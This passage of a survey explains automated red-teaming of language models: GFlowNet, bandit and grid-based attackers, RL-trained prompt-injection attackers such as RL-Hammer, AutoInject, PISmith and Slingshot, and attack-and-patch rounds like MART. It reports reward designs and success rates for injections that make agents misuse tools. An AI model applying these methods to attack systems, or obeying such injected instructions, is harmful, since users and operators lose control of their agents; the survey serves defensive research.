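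Sampling in proportion to reward preserves variety only when the reward is not too steep, so the choice of β matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1, which in effect raises the judge's score to the tenth power. An attack that scores 0.9 then gets about 357 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. If we used the success rates from the two-kinds example as scores, the target shares would be 98% and 2%, the same as after ten rounds of multiplying.

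Naturalness can also outweigh success in the reward. Lee and colleagues print three attacks that the judge scored almost equally, but A₀ gave the shortest a log-probability of −26 and the other two −83 and −88. With γ at 1, as in their runs, the attack at −83 would need a judge's score about 300 times higher to match the reward of the attack at −26.

Their second phase makes these settings matter less. They kept every attack from the first phase with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100. They then went back to the model as it was before the first phase and trained it to imitate these attacks, weighting them all equally, so that one that barely passed the thresholds counted as much as one that scored 1, much as in DiveR-CT. This smoothing phase took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

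### Results of the GFlowNet method

The attacker was again a small GPT-2, first trained on 3,003 existing harmful requests. The table shows attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with safety training, then tested on ten other models. Success is the share of 1,024 single attempts that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, classified as toxic.

| Attacker | Success against Gemma 2B | Success against ten other models |
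|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 shown five examples, no training | 18% | 8–27% |
| Reward and KL penalty only | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on Mistral 7B |
| Curiosity method | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first phase only | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85% | 23–77% |

The attacker trained with a reward and a KL penalty wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on Gemma 2B and also happened to work on Mistral 7B. The smoothed GFlowNet's success rate was 13 percentage points lower against the original defender, but its attacks transferred to all ten others. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks from an attacker trained on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024.

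The first phase alone did worse against Gemma 2B than an untrained model given five examples. It had worked well against defenders without safety training, and Lee and colleagues suspect that it struggled here because successes were rare. Most of the final success therefore depends on the smoothing, which no longer samples in proportion to reward. The first phase helped by finding attacks worth collecting. Against Llama 2, it collected 9,021, and the smoothed attacker succeeded 63% of the time with an average cosine distance of 0.68. That distance includes differences in subject, because this attacker wasn't assigned one.

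The curiosity method's failure to find any successes is probably due more to its settings than to novelty rewards in general. A curiosity method did find successes in Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, and Hong and colleagues had warned that the method's weights need tuning. Results also depend on the judge. When Lee and colleagues trained a GFlowNet with an older hate-speech classifier as judge, it learned to draw plain refusals. The classifier scored these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less.

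The researchers also tested whether varied attacks make better training data. They trained copies of Gemma 2B to refuse the attacks from each method, then tried every method's attacks on every copy. The copy trained on the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks was the most resistant to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, while the other copies remained vulnerable to the GFlowNet's attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, though such benchmarks do not measure over-refusal. The design of the comparison almost guarantees an advantage for varied attacks, since a training set of 1,024 copies of one prompt covers only that prompt. The researchers also did not train the attackers further against the new defenders, so the test does not show how long the protection would last.

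### The KL penalty has the same optimum

There is an objection to the idea that GFlowNets sample while ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. Write R(x) for an attack's average reward and define

A*(x) = A₀(x) · exp( R(x)/β ) / Z

where Z now makes these probabilities add up to 1. The KL-penalised objective J(A) that most attackers maximise can then be rewritten as

J(A) = β log Z − β · KL(A ‖ A*)

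Since Z does not depend on A, the objective is largest when A equals A*. The best attacker under a KL penalty is therefore also a sampler. When the reward is s(x) and γ is 1, its distribution is the GFlowNet target. Adding an entropy bonus of weight λ_E corresponds to setting γ to 1 + λ_E/β. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy.

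If every attack in a batch were newly sampled from the current attacker, the average gradient of the GFlowNet loss would be twice the gradient of KL(A ‖ A*), so both methods would push the attacker in the same direction. Any difference in practice must come from how the designer scales the reward and which attacks the training uses.

The scale of the reward matters because most attackers receive a reward between 0 and 1, whereas s(x) is a logarithm. In the two-kinds example, a KL-penalised attacker with rewards of 0.3 and 0.2 and equal starting shares ends up writing the two kinds 73% and 27% of the time if β is 0.1. At Tava's β of 0.005, the first kind outweighs the second by nearly 500 million to one. A β of about 0.25 gives 60% and 40%, but then an attack certain to succeed gets only about 55 times the weight of one certain to fail, which is too little to bring out attacks that A₀ rarely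 writes. If the rewards are logarithms and β is 1, the two kinds also settle at 60% and 40%, but an attack that scores 0.9 gets 900 times the weight of one that scores 0.001. GRPO also rescales the rewards without rescaling the KL penalty. In a group of 16 with two successes, this has the same effect as cutting β to a third.

The other difference is that a GFlowNet can reuse old attacks. Suppose two kinds of attack have target shares of 60% and 40%, but the second kind, which succeeds 20% of the time, has fallen to a 2% share. An attacker that learns only from fresh groups of 16 attacks will see a success of the second kind in about 6% of groups, so it has little chance to correct the imbalance. A GFlowNet can also train on a stored example of that kind. With Z at its correct value, the loss on that example is about 9, compared with 0.24 for an example of the dominant kind, so the update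 mostly restores the neglected kind. But the store helps only with attacks that the attacker has already found. Zhao and colleagues object that the method gives no incentive to look for new kinds and depends on the 3,003 initial requests to get started.

Lee and colleagues' comparison does not separate these effects, because their KL-penalised attacker both used a reward between 0 and 1 and lacked a store of old attacks. They tried the curiosity method as the collector for the second phase, but it found no attacks to save. Their results are good evidence for saving successful attacks and training on them again, but weaker evidence for the GFlowNet loss itself, since a KL-penalised attacker with a logarithmic reward and the same store might have done as well. A later study, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), found that the method had high success rates in 12 experiments in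 Turkish and English, but that the attacks were very similar to one another.

### Keeping variety outside the attacker

A designer can also leave the attacker's parameters alone and store the variety somewhere else. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

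1. Pick an attack from the grid and a different cell to fill, preferring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's risk, then its style, and discard the result if it is too close to the original.
3. Send the new attack to the defender.
4. Have a judge model compare the reply with the one that the cell's current attack drew, and keep whichever attack drew the less safe reply.

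In the two-kinds example, each kind would have its own cell. Attacks compete only within a cell, so the kind that succeeds 30% of the time could never displace the kind that succeeds 20% of the time. A working attack in one cell can still help the others, because the rewriting model can adapt it to a new combination. The search did worse when the researchers removed this transfer between cells.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. These rates cover only the 100 attacks that survived a long selection, so they are not comparable with a trained attacker's success rate per attempt. The grid also guarantees only the variety that its designers thought of, because a style missing from the list has no cell and different tricks in the same style compete for one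 cell.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One (2026) used a much larger space, made up of combinations of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from a public collection. An earlier method picked a request and some tactics at random and asked an attacker model to combine them. Zymet and colleagues instead trained a network of about 2,200 parameters to choose the combinations, and left the attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, unchanged.

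The choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown odds, in which a player must divide attempts between options that have paid off and options not yet tried. For each attack, the network considers 500 random combinations. It estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is, draws a random value from the resulting bell curve, and picks the combination with the highest draw. A doubtful combination therefore sometimes beats a reliable one. After each attempt, the network updates its estimates, and it never reuses a combination that has already succeeded. One setting controls the uncertainty, and the researchers compared a cautious version that explores widely with an aggressive one that exploits what works. These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B:

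| How combinations were chosen | Success per attempt | Different requests among successes | Similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9% | 864 of 876 | 0.26 |
| Cautious bandit | 16% | 1,321 of 1,552 | 0.27 |
| Aggressive bandit | 45% | 1,052 of 4,500 | 0.35 |

The cautious version found more successes with almost no loss of variety. The aggressive version used each successful request more than four times on average, so some narrowing returned, in a milder form, even though the attacker was untrained. It narrowed mainly in its choice of requests and kept using many different tactics. What the bandit learned also carried over to another defender. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded on 25% of attempts against Llama 3 70B, almost three times the rate for random choices.

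On HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per request, the aggressive version achieved 93% of goals against Llama 3 70B, compared with 24% for Rainbow Teaming. But Zymet and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. They also point out that methods which invent their own tactics can find undocumented ones, while their bandit can only recombine the tactics in its collection.

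### Tests on newer defenders

Most of these results are for defenders released in 2024 or earlier. The newest defender in the 2026 bandit experiments, for example, is Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. *Active Attacks* (2025) partly retests the earlier methods, using GFlowNets as a baseline and including Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, among its defenders. It found that existing methods struggled to produce attacks from different categories. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) replaces the training loss with a contrastive version and compares it with both the original GFlowNet method and Rainbow Teaming.

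The ranking of the methods may not hold for the strongest current models. Novelty rewards, GFlowNets and the bandit all learn from successful attacks, and the first phase of GFlowNet training already faltered against a safety-trained defender with two billion parameters.

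## Training an attacker when almost every attack fails (RL-Hammer and its successors)

Against a well-defended model, an untrained attacker may succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, about 0.8% of GRPO groups of eight attacks contain a success, and the attacker learns nothing from the rest. Researchers call this problem reward sparsity. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, ran into it when they trained an attacker to write prompt injections. Plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with no special defence. Against commercial models and models trained to resist injections, its success rate stayed near zero even after long training.

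A developer training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems, but in red-teaming the defender largely determines the difficulty. To help the attacker learn when almost every attack fails, researchers have tried adding an easier defender, giving partial credit for failed attacks, putting more weight on rare successes, and choosing goals on which attacks sometimes work.

### An easier defender alongside the hard one

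Wen and colleagues' attacker, RL-Hammer, started as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and rewrites it as a prompt injection, which the researchers place in a tool's output. A program then checks whether the defender called the right tool with the right parameters.

Practising on an easy defender first did not work. The attacker overfitted to it and earned almost nothing when training moved on to GPT-4o. But partway through the easy training, it occasionally wrote attacks that also worked on a harder model. The researchers therefore tested every attack on both defenders from the start, so that such attacks earned extra reward as soon as they appeared:

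| Attack succeeds against | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both defenders | 1 |
| Only the hard defender | α |
| Only the easy defender | 1 − α |
| Neither | 0 |

If α is 0.5, the reward is the fraction of defenders beaten. Suppose that in a group of eight attacks, five fail, two beat only the easy defender and one beats both. Their advantages are about −0.71, +0.71 and +2.12, so training reinforces the attack that beat both most strongly and the two partial successes less strongly. Once all eight attacks beat the easy defender, that part of the reward is the same for all of them and cancels out, so only results against the hard defender affect training. In the ablations, which removed one technique at a time, training on the hard defender alone kept rewards close to zero throughout. With an all-or-nothing reward, the attacker learned much more slowly than with the graded one and produced weaker attacks.

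Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. With the penalty in place, even at a β of 0.01, the attacker converged on noticeably worse attacks. A penalty this small is minor compared with the reward for a success, but it probably matters because it is the only term that still updates the attacker when every attack in a group fails. It then pulls the attacker back towards the reference model and away from whatever it has just started to learn.

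The last technique was a format rule, which the researchers added because the attacker sometimes wrote extremely long, repetitive text without one. They required the attacker to put each attack between markers and rewarded only attacks that both succeeded and followed the format. They also tried a separate bonus for correct format, but even when the bonus was small, the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight attacks in a group fail and four of them receive a bonus of 0.01 for format, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attacks had succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues also rewarded correct format, apparently without this problem, but their untrained attacker already succeeded fairly often, so format was less often the only difference within a group.

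The main test used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent has only the tool for the user's task and the tool that the attacker wants it to use. The table shows success rates with one attack per case:

| Defender | Untrained attacker | Trained only on the easy defender | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
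| GPT-5 (trained with GPT-5-mini as well) | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 13% | 77% |

Wen and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 80% against every defender, but their own results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are lower. When transferred to other models, the attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the one trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark that gives the agent all the tools in its environment, success fell to 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of those attacks failed because the agents lacked the skill to carry out the goals, which they achieved only 63% and 40% of the time even when the user asked directly.

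Several of these defenders had scored almost perfectly against fixed attacks. The developers of Meta-SecAlign, a family of Llama models trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported attack success rates of at most 2% against the 70B version on several agent benchmarks. An attacker trained on the 8B version reached 99% against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had made the general case in the same month, using attacks that adapt to each defence, including reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. According to *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), these attacks substantially or completely broke defences that had reported near-zero success rates. A test on fixed attacks measures whether a defence stops those attacks, and developers may have trained it on very similar ones, whereas a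 real attacker can study the defence first. However, adaptive tests assume a particular level of access to the defender. The evolutionary search used the defender's full output, which someone who plants text in an email usually cannot see.

### High diversity scores for the same attack

RL-Hammer tended to converge on a single pattern that it used for every goal. In some runs, it put the same sentences before and after each goal, so an adversary could have copied them without needing the attacker model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, so training several attackers gives some variety but takes several times the compute.

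To get variety from a single attacker, Wen and colleagues added a reward for low similarity between attacks, and tried four ways of measuring it. BLEU counts shared word sequences. BERTScore matches the words of one text to the most similar words of the other, taking context into account. The third measure compares embeddings of whole texts, and for the fourth GPT-4o-mini judged how alike the attacks were. Lower scores mean more varied attacks:

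| Similarity measure in the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Judge model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge model | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

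Each attacker improved on the measure in its reward and still succeeded almost every time. But when the researchers read the attacks, they often found the same strategy. The attacker trained with BLEU varied its capital letters and swapped words. The one trained with embeddings opened each attack with a different, irrelevant question and then repeated the same core. As a simplified example, if an embedding were the sum of one part for the core and an equally large, perpendicular part for the question, two attacks with the same core but different questions would have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1.

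The other measures would not reliably have revealed the problem. BLEU training did show a sign of it, because embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72 while the wording diverged. But the attacker trained with embeddings improved on all four measures, and the judge model rated its attacks as almost completely different. Combining two measures produced low scores on both, but that doesn't show that the strategies differed.

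The defender in this experiment seems to have been the undefended Llama model, because the goals on their own succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate as against that model in the main test. Adding irrelevant text might reduce the success rate more against a stronger defender. Even so, these results cast doubt on any claim of diversity based only on automatic scores, including the embedding distances used in most earlier work on novelty rewards.

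### Comparing each attack with the best so far

A second defender is not always available, and an outside attacker rarely controls the target system well enough to add one. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) instead uses a comparison to give partial credit. Its method, AutoInject, trains a small attacker separately on each pair of a user task and an injected goal in AgentDojo. The attacker writes only a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which AutoInject adds to a fixed, hand-written injection.

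AgentDojo's programs check whether the agent carried out the injected goal and whether it completed the user's task. GPT-4o-mini then compares the new suffix with the best one so far, reasons about which is more likely to succeed, and gives a verdict. The probability it assigns to the new suffix is the preference score. Eight failed suffixes will usually get eight different scores, so GRPO can rank them. The full reward is

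R = 0.7 × goal achieved + 0.3 × user's task completed + γ × preference

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 by the time the attacker has used half its budget of 260 queries.

Early in training, GPT-4o-mini's preference score can outweigh success at the attack. A failed suffix that leaves the user's task intact and has a preference score of 0.9 earns 0.3 + 0.72, or 1.02. One that achieves the goal but disrupts the user's task, with a preference score of 0.3, earns only 0.94. In the published algorithm, the best suffix also keeps its original score. Late in training, a successful but disruptive suffix can earn at most 0.8, so it could never replace that early failure as the suffix against which others are compared. Training on a pair stops once a suffix both achieves the goal and leaves the user's task intact, which limits this problem.

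On balance, the comparisons helped. The researchers removed parts of the method in tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with these success rates:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 37% |
| Without comparisons | 95% | 25% |
| Without training the attacker | 88% | 19% |
| Without either | 91% | 17% |

Comparisons added 12 points against GPT-5-nano but little against GPT-4.1-nano, where attacks already succeeded often. They also helped little unless the attacker was learning from them.

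Across all of AgentDojo's 949 pairs, AutoInject succeeded on 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24% and 2% for the best hand-written attacks. However, AutoInject could make up to 260 queries per pair, and the hand-written attacks could not. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, it succeeded on 22% of an especially hard set, which is only 7 of 32 pairs.

Agents also seemed to complete more of their users' tasks under attack than without one. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under AutoInject and 80% with no attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for completing the user's task. Their scoring rule probably contributes too, because it counts a task as completed if the agent completed it during any successful attack or, when no attack succeeded, on any attempt. Like ASR@8, this gives a higher figure than a single attempt would.

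Unlike RL-Hammer, AutoInject kept the KL penalty, with a β of 1.0 against most defenders. The penalty may do less harm here because the comparisons provide a signal from the first group, and because the attacker needs only one working suffix for each pair. It did not stop the attacker from repeatedly using a family of nearly meaningless suffixes, one of which worked on 70 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that these suffixes came from examples in the attacker's prompt.

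They also compared how well AutoInject and RL-Hammer transfer to other models and tasks after training on GPT-5-nano. AutoInject did significantly better on four of five defenders, though the test had only eight pairs. RL-Hammer also had only 3,900 queries for training, while the settings in Wen and colleagues' paper imply about 99,000 attacks.

### Keeping rare successes from narrowing the search

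An attacker that succeeds only occasionally can overfit to those few successes. Yin and colleagues observed this when they trained an attacker with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Its entropy collapsed before it had found anything broadly effective. As its attacks became more alike, it became less likely to discover new ones, which narrowed its output further.

A KL penalty includes some protection against this, since it splits into two parts:

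KL(A ‖ A₀) = −H(A) + H(A, A₀)

H(A) is the attacker's entropy, so minimising the first part keeps its output varied. The second part, the cross-entropy, grows when the attacker writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, so minimising it discourages unusual attacks. Yin and colleagues' method, PISmith, drops the second part and keeps an entropy bonus. When every attack fails, this bonus is the only training signal, and without a limit it would push the output towards random words. The bonus therefore applies only when entropy is below a cap. Its weight also falls as the average reward r̄ rises, from 0.01 when no attacks succeed to 0.001 when half do.

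PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by a weight:

w(r̄) = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5 if r̄ is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise

If one attack in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage under plain GRPO is about +3.74, and the 14 failures get −0.27 each, for a total of −3.74. The weight of about 4.5 raises the success to +16.7 and leaves the failures unchanged. Yin and colleagues argue that this suits red-teaming because a success reveals a specific weakness, whereas a failure gives little information about what would work.

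Across 13 benchmarks of question answering, summarising and similar tasks, plain GRPO succeeded on an average of 5% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The weighting alone raised this to 9%, the entropy bonus alone to 57%, and both together to 87%. RL-Hammer reached 48% with the same attacker model and training data, and needed twice as many training queries because it attacked two defenders. On InjecAgent, where RL-Hammer already did well, the two methods reached 99% and 98% against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

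PISmith offers less evidence about variety. Its prompt already specifies the kind of attack to write on these benchmarks, so the entropy bonus mostly encourages different versions of one approach. High entropy is also compatible with the superficial variation that Wen and colleagues found.

PISmith also needs some successful attacks to learn from. When every attack in a group fails, the advantage is zero, so weighting it has no effect, and more randomness helps only if it can lead the attacker to a working attack. *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) reports that against frontier models every attack in every group received zero reward, so PISmith could not train an effective attacker. It proposes a curriculum that orders training from easier to harder. Successes are also scarce when the defender learns too, and one response in that setting is to start with an attacker that is already trained.

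### Verifying success through tool calls

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, partly avoided the problem through their choice of tasks. Their attacker, Slingshot, has no tools and must talk another agent, the operator, into using its tools for something it would normally refuse. They trained it on 70 tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time. At those rates, between 63% and 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. They also trained against two versions of the operator, one with extra instructions to be careful about security.

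A program checks whether the operator made the required tool calls with the right arguments, or whether sensitive text leaked. The attacker therefore gets no success reward if the operator only claims to have sent an email. The researchers also excluded tasks the operator lacked the skill to complete, since training on those would teach the attacker to give clearer instructions instead of getting past a refusal.

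On 41 harder tasks not seen in training, Slingshot succeeded on 67% of single attempts against Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker. It learned to send short messages that read like commands, rather than the elaborate multi-turn persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected. The main attacker's limit of 64 tokens per turn forced some of this brevity, but another attacker, trained with a single turn and a limit of 1,024 tokens, still wrote messages of only about 70 tokens. When the researchers removed a penalty for gibberish, attacks often used the full token limit, mostly by repeating the same demand.

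The success of such a uniform attack depends heavily on the defender. It succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 41% for an untrained attacker with a plain prompt. Against GPT-5 Nano, training made the attacker worse, reducing its success rate from 2.6% to 0.3%. Checking for a tool call verifies that an attack worked, but it doesn't give the attacker an incentive to look for a different one.

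### What partial credit teaches

Slingshot's reward also included partial credit. A judge model scored the coherence of the attacker's strategy from 0 to 1, whether or not the attack worked. Slingshot added this score to the 1 point for success, then halved the total if the operator refused at any point. A coherent attack that failed without drawing a refusal could earn 0.9, while one that succeeded after an initial refusal, with a coherence score of 0.5, earned 0.75. This favoured attacks that avoided refusals over ones that recovered from them, and may have contributed to the short, single-message style.

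Removing the coherence score lowered success from 67% to 58.5%, which suggests that the score helped overall. But the version without it was trained on single messages, while the main version was trained on conversations. In a separate comparison, that difference alone was associated with a gap of about four points in peak success, so the benefit of partial credit may be smaller than 8.5 points.

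A graded reward is therefore likely to steer an attacker towards whatever is easiest to score, especially while real successes are missing. The format bonus in RL-Hammer is the clearest case. Partial credit for beating an easier defender is safer because the attacker cannot earn it without a working attack, though it can still overspecialise in that defender's weaknesses. AutoInject and Slingshot reward attacks that another model rates as promising, which may favour conventional attacks. Both methods nevertheless raised program-verified success rates, so their attackers cannot have learned only to get high ratings from that model. PISmith avoids partial credit but is more vulnerable to errors by the judge. On its 13 main benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini judges success in both training and testing, so an attacker that learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well in the test.

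## Attacking and patching in rounds (MART and Active Attacks)

The simplest way to stop an attacker from relying on one trick is to make that trick stop working. A developer trains or prompts an attacker, collects the attacks that succeed, fine-tunes the defender to handle them, and then attacks the updated defender. Each repetition is called a round, and the fine-tuning that ends it is called a patch.

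### MART's four rounds

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this schedule at Meta in *MART*. Attacker and defender both started as copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had no specific safety training. The team wrote about 2,400 attacks by hand and set aside about 700 for testing. The attacker learned from the rest to turn one attack into another on the same subject and in the same style.

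In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the attacks that had worked in the previous round. The defender answered them, and two reward models scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. The two sides then received different training data:

- The attacker received pairs of attacks. Each pair contained a new attack that had drawn an unsafe answer and the older attack it came from, and the attacker learned to write the new one when given the older one.
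- The defender received its own answers that had scored well on both safety and helpfulness, along with the attacks that had prompted them.

An attack that worked therefore entered the attacker's training data but usually not the defender's, because there was no good answer to train the defender on. The exceptions were the first round, when a safety instruction helped the defender write better answers, and the last, when it wrote several answers to each attack. In between, the defender trained on attacks it already handled well, so any protection against successful attacks had to come from generalisation.

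The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe:

| Attacks | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public collection | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest attacks | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

As scored by the reward model, the rate of unsafe responses to the hand-written attacks fell by 85% in relative terms. Human raters found a smaller drop on the same attacks, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The human ratings are safer to rely on, because the reward model had also chosen the training data. The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round, so it could still find weaknesses after a patch. By the fourth round, only one attack in ten worked, and Ge and colleagues stopped because they could no longer collect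 enough training data.

Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3–4% on everyday questions and barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an over-cautious model is most likely to refuse.

The researchers also tried attacks that end in a nonsensical string found by gradient-based search. These drew the most unsafe answers in the first round but lost their effect after the first patch. Training on them did little to protect the defender from attacks in ordinary language.

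### How a patch sends the attacker elsewhere

MART patches the defender to make it safer. *Active Attacks* also uses patches to make the attacker explore. It trains a GFlowNet attacker, which aims to sample attacks in proportion to their reward, for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps except the last, the researchers do the following:

1. Take all the successful attacks collected so far, from every round.
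2. Have the defender write a refusal to each one, under an instruction to refuse, and fine-tune it on these refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting parameters and empty the store of attacks it learns from.

The researchers keep a separate collection of successful attacks through every reset. After five rounds, they train the attacker once more, this time to imitate attacks from the whole collection, and use 1,024 of the attacker's attacks to fine-tune the defender they evaluate.

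The homework helper shows why this increases variety. Its four framings (a story, a language it handles poorly, a claim to be a teacher, and many small requests) start with success rates of 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Suppose that the attacker's only reward is for success and that it begins each round by using all four equally. As in the example with two kinds of attack, each update multiplies a framing's share by its success rate and rescales the shares. A round lasts ten updates, and the patch at the end cuts the most common framing's success rate to 5% without affecting the others. These are the attacker's shares at the end of each round:

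| Framing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Three rounds pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 98% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Poorly handled language | 2% | 85% | 0% | 29% |
| Claim to be a teacher | 0.3% | 14% | 90% | 35% |
| Many small requests | 0.03% | 1% | 10% | 4% |

The attacker settles on a different framing in each round, so the pooled attacks cover three framings about equally, even though the reward does not include a term for diversity. If the helper were never patched, only about one attack in 190,000 would use anything but the story after 30 updates. The small requests remain rare even in the pool, and the developer would need a fourth round to find them reliably.

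Restarting the attacker matters because a patch is rarely perfect. If the attacker from round 1 carried on into round 2, 98% of its attacks would still tell a story. Even if only 5% of those story attacks succeeded, 55% of groups of 16 attacks would contain a successful one, while only 17% would contain a success with any other framing. The attacker could easily keep refining the story framing. After a restart, almost every group contains a success with an unpatched framing. The store must also be cleared, because it records rewards earned against the old defender.

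Patching also avoids the need to define diversity in advance. Two attacks count as different if the defender can learn to resist one and remain vulnerable to the other. RL-Hammer's irrelevant opening questions, for example, would not help it against a defender that had learned to resist the core of the attack.

All this depends on how far a patch generalises. If the helper learns to refuse only the exact stories in its training data, the attacker can get past it with slightly different ones. But a helper that refuses every request mentioning a story will turn away pupils who want help with their creative writing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that updating the defender may only delay the narrowing of the attacker's range.

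### Comparison with a fixed defender

The main comparison in *Active Attacks* is with the method of Lee and colleagues, which trains the same kind of attacker against a fixed defender. Both attackers had the same number of training steps. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each defender on attacks from each method, then attacked both copies. These are success rates per attempt, averaged over three runs:

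| Defender | GFlowNet attacks on the GFlowNet-trained copy | Active Attacks on the GFlowNet-trained copy | GFlowNet attacks on the Active Attacks-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.2% | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 31.3% | 0.26% |

A defender trained on GFlowNet attacks looks almost safe when tested only with more GFlowNet attacks. The paper's abstract describes the Qwen result as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, more than 400-fold. But the two figures come from different attackers against different defenders, so their ratio does not measure how much the attacker improved. The asymmetry between them is still good evidence that the new attacks cover most of what the old ones did and more. The size of the asymmetry is uncertain because the 31.28% for Qwen has a standard deviation of 26 points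 and the 26.2% for Gemma has one of 37 points.

The new attacks had wider coverage but succeeded slightly less often against unpatched defenders, at 89% on average compared with 97% for the GFlowNet's attacks. With the Qwen defender, the GFlowNet training took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and patching added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%.

The same schedule improved attackers trained with plain reinforcement learning and with novelty rewards, so the benefit does not depend on the GFlowNet objective. But the researchers did not test restarting the attacker without patching the target model. Some of the gain may come from pooling five separate searches, since Wen and colleagues had found that attackers trained from different random seeds settle on different patterns.

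The researchers measured variety by sorting attacks into Llama Guard's 11 categories of harm and calculating how often two attacks fall into different categories. In the published samples, most of the GFlowNet's attacks ask how to find out where somebody lives, while the new attacks cover six categories. However, this measures only variety of subject. The attacks are at most 20 tokens long and mostly plain questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether patching would lead an attacker to new methods of persuasion or disguise.

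Some of the new subjects also come from the judge's mistakes. One attack counted as successful is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, and the defender's reply names a standard treatment. As patches remove the easy successes, replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful make up a larger share of the successes left for the attacker to find.

### When the defender forgets a patch

Suppose that training the homework helper to distrust users who claim to be teachers undoes its training on stories. It would score well against the latest attacks, but the earlier story attacks would work again. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes this general problem, catastrophic forgetting, as a loss of proficiency on earlier tasks after later fine-tuning. The usual remedy is rehearsal, or replay, which mixes old training data with the new.

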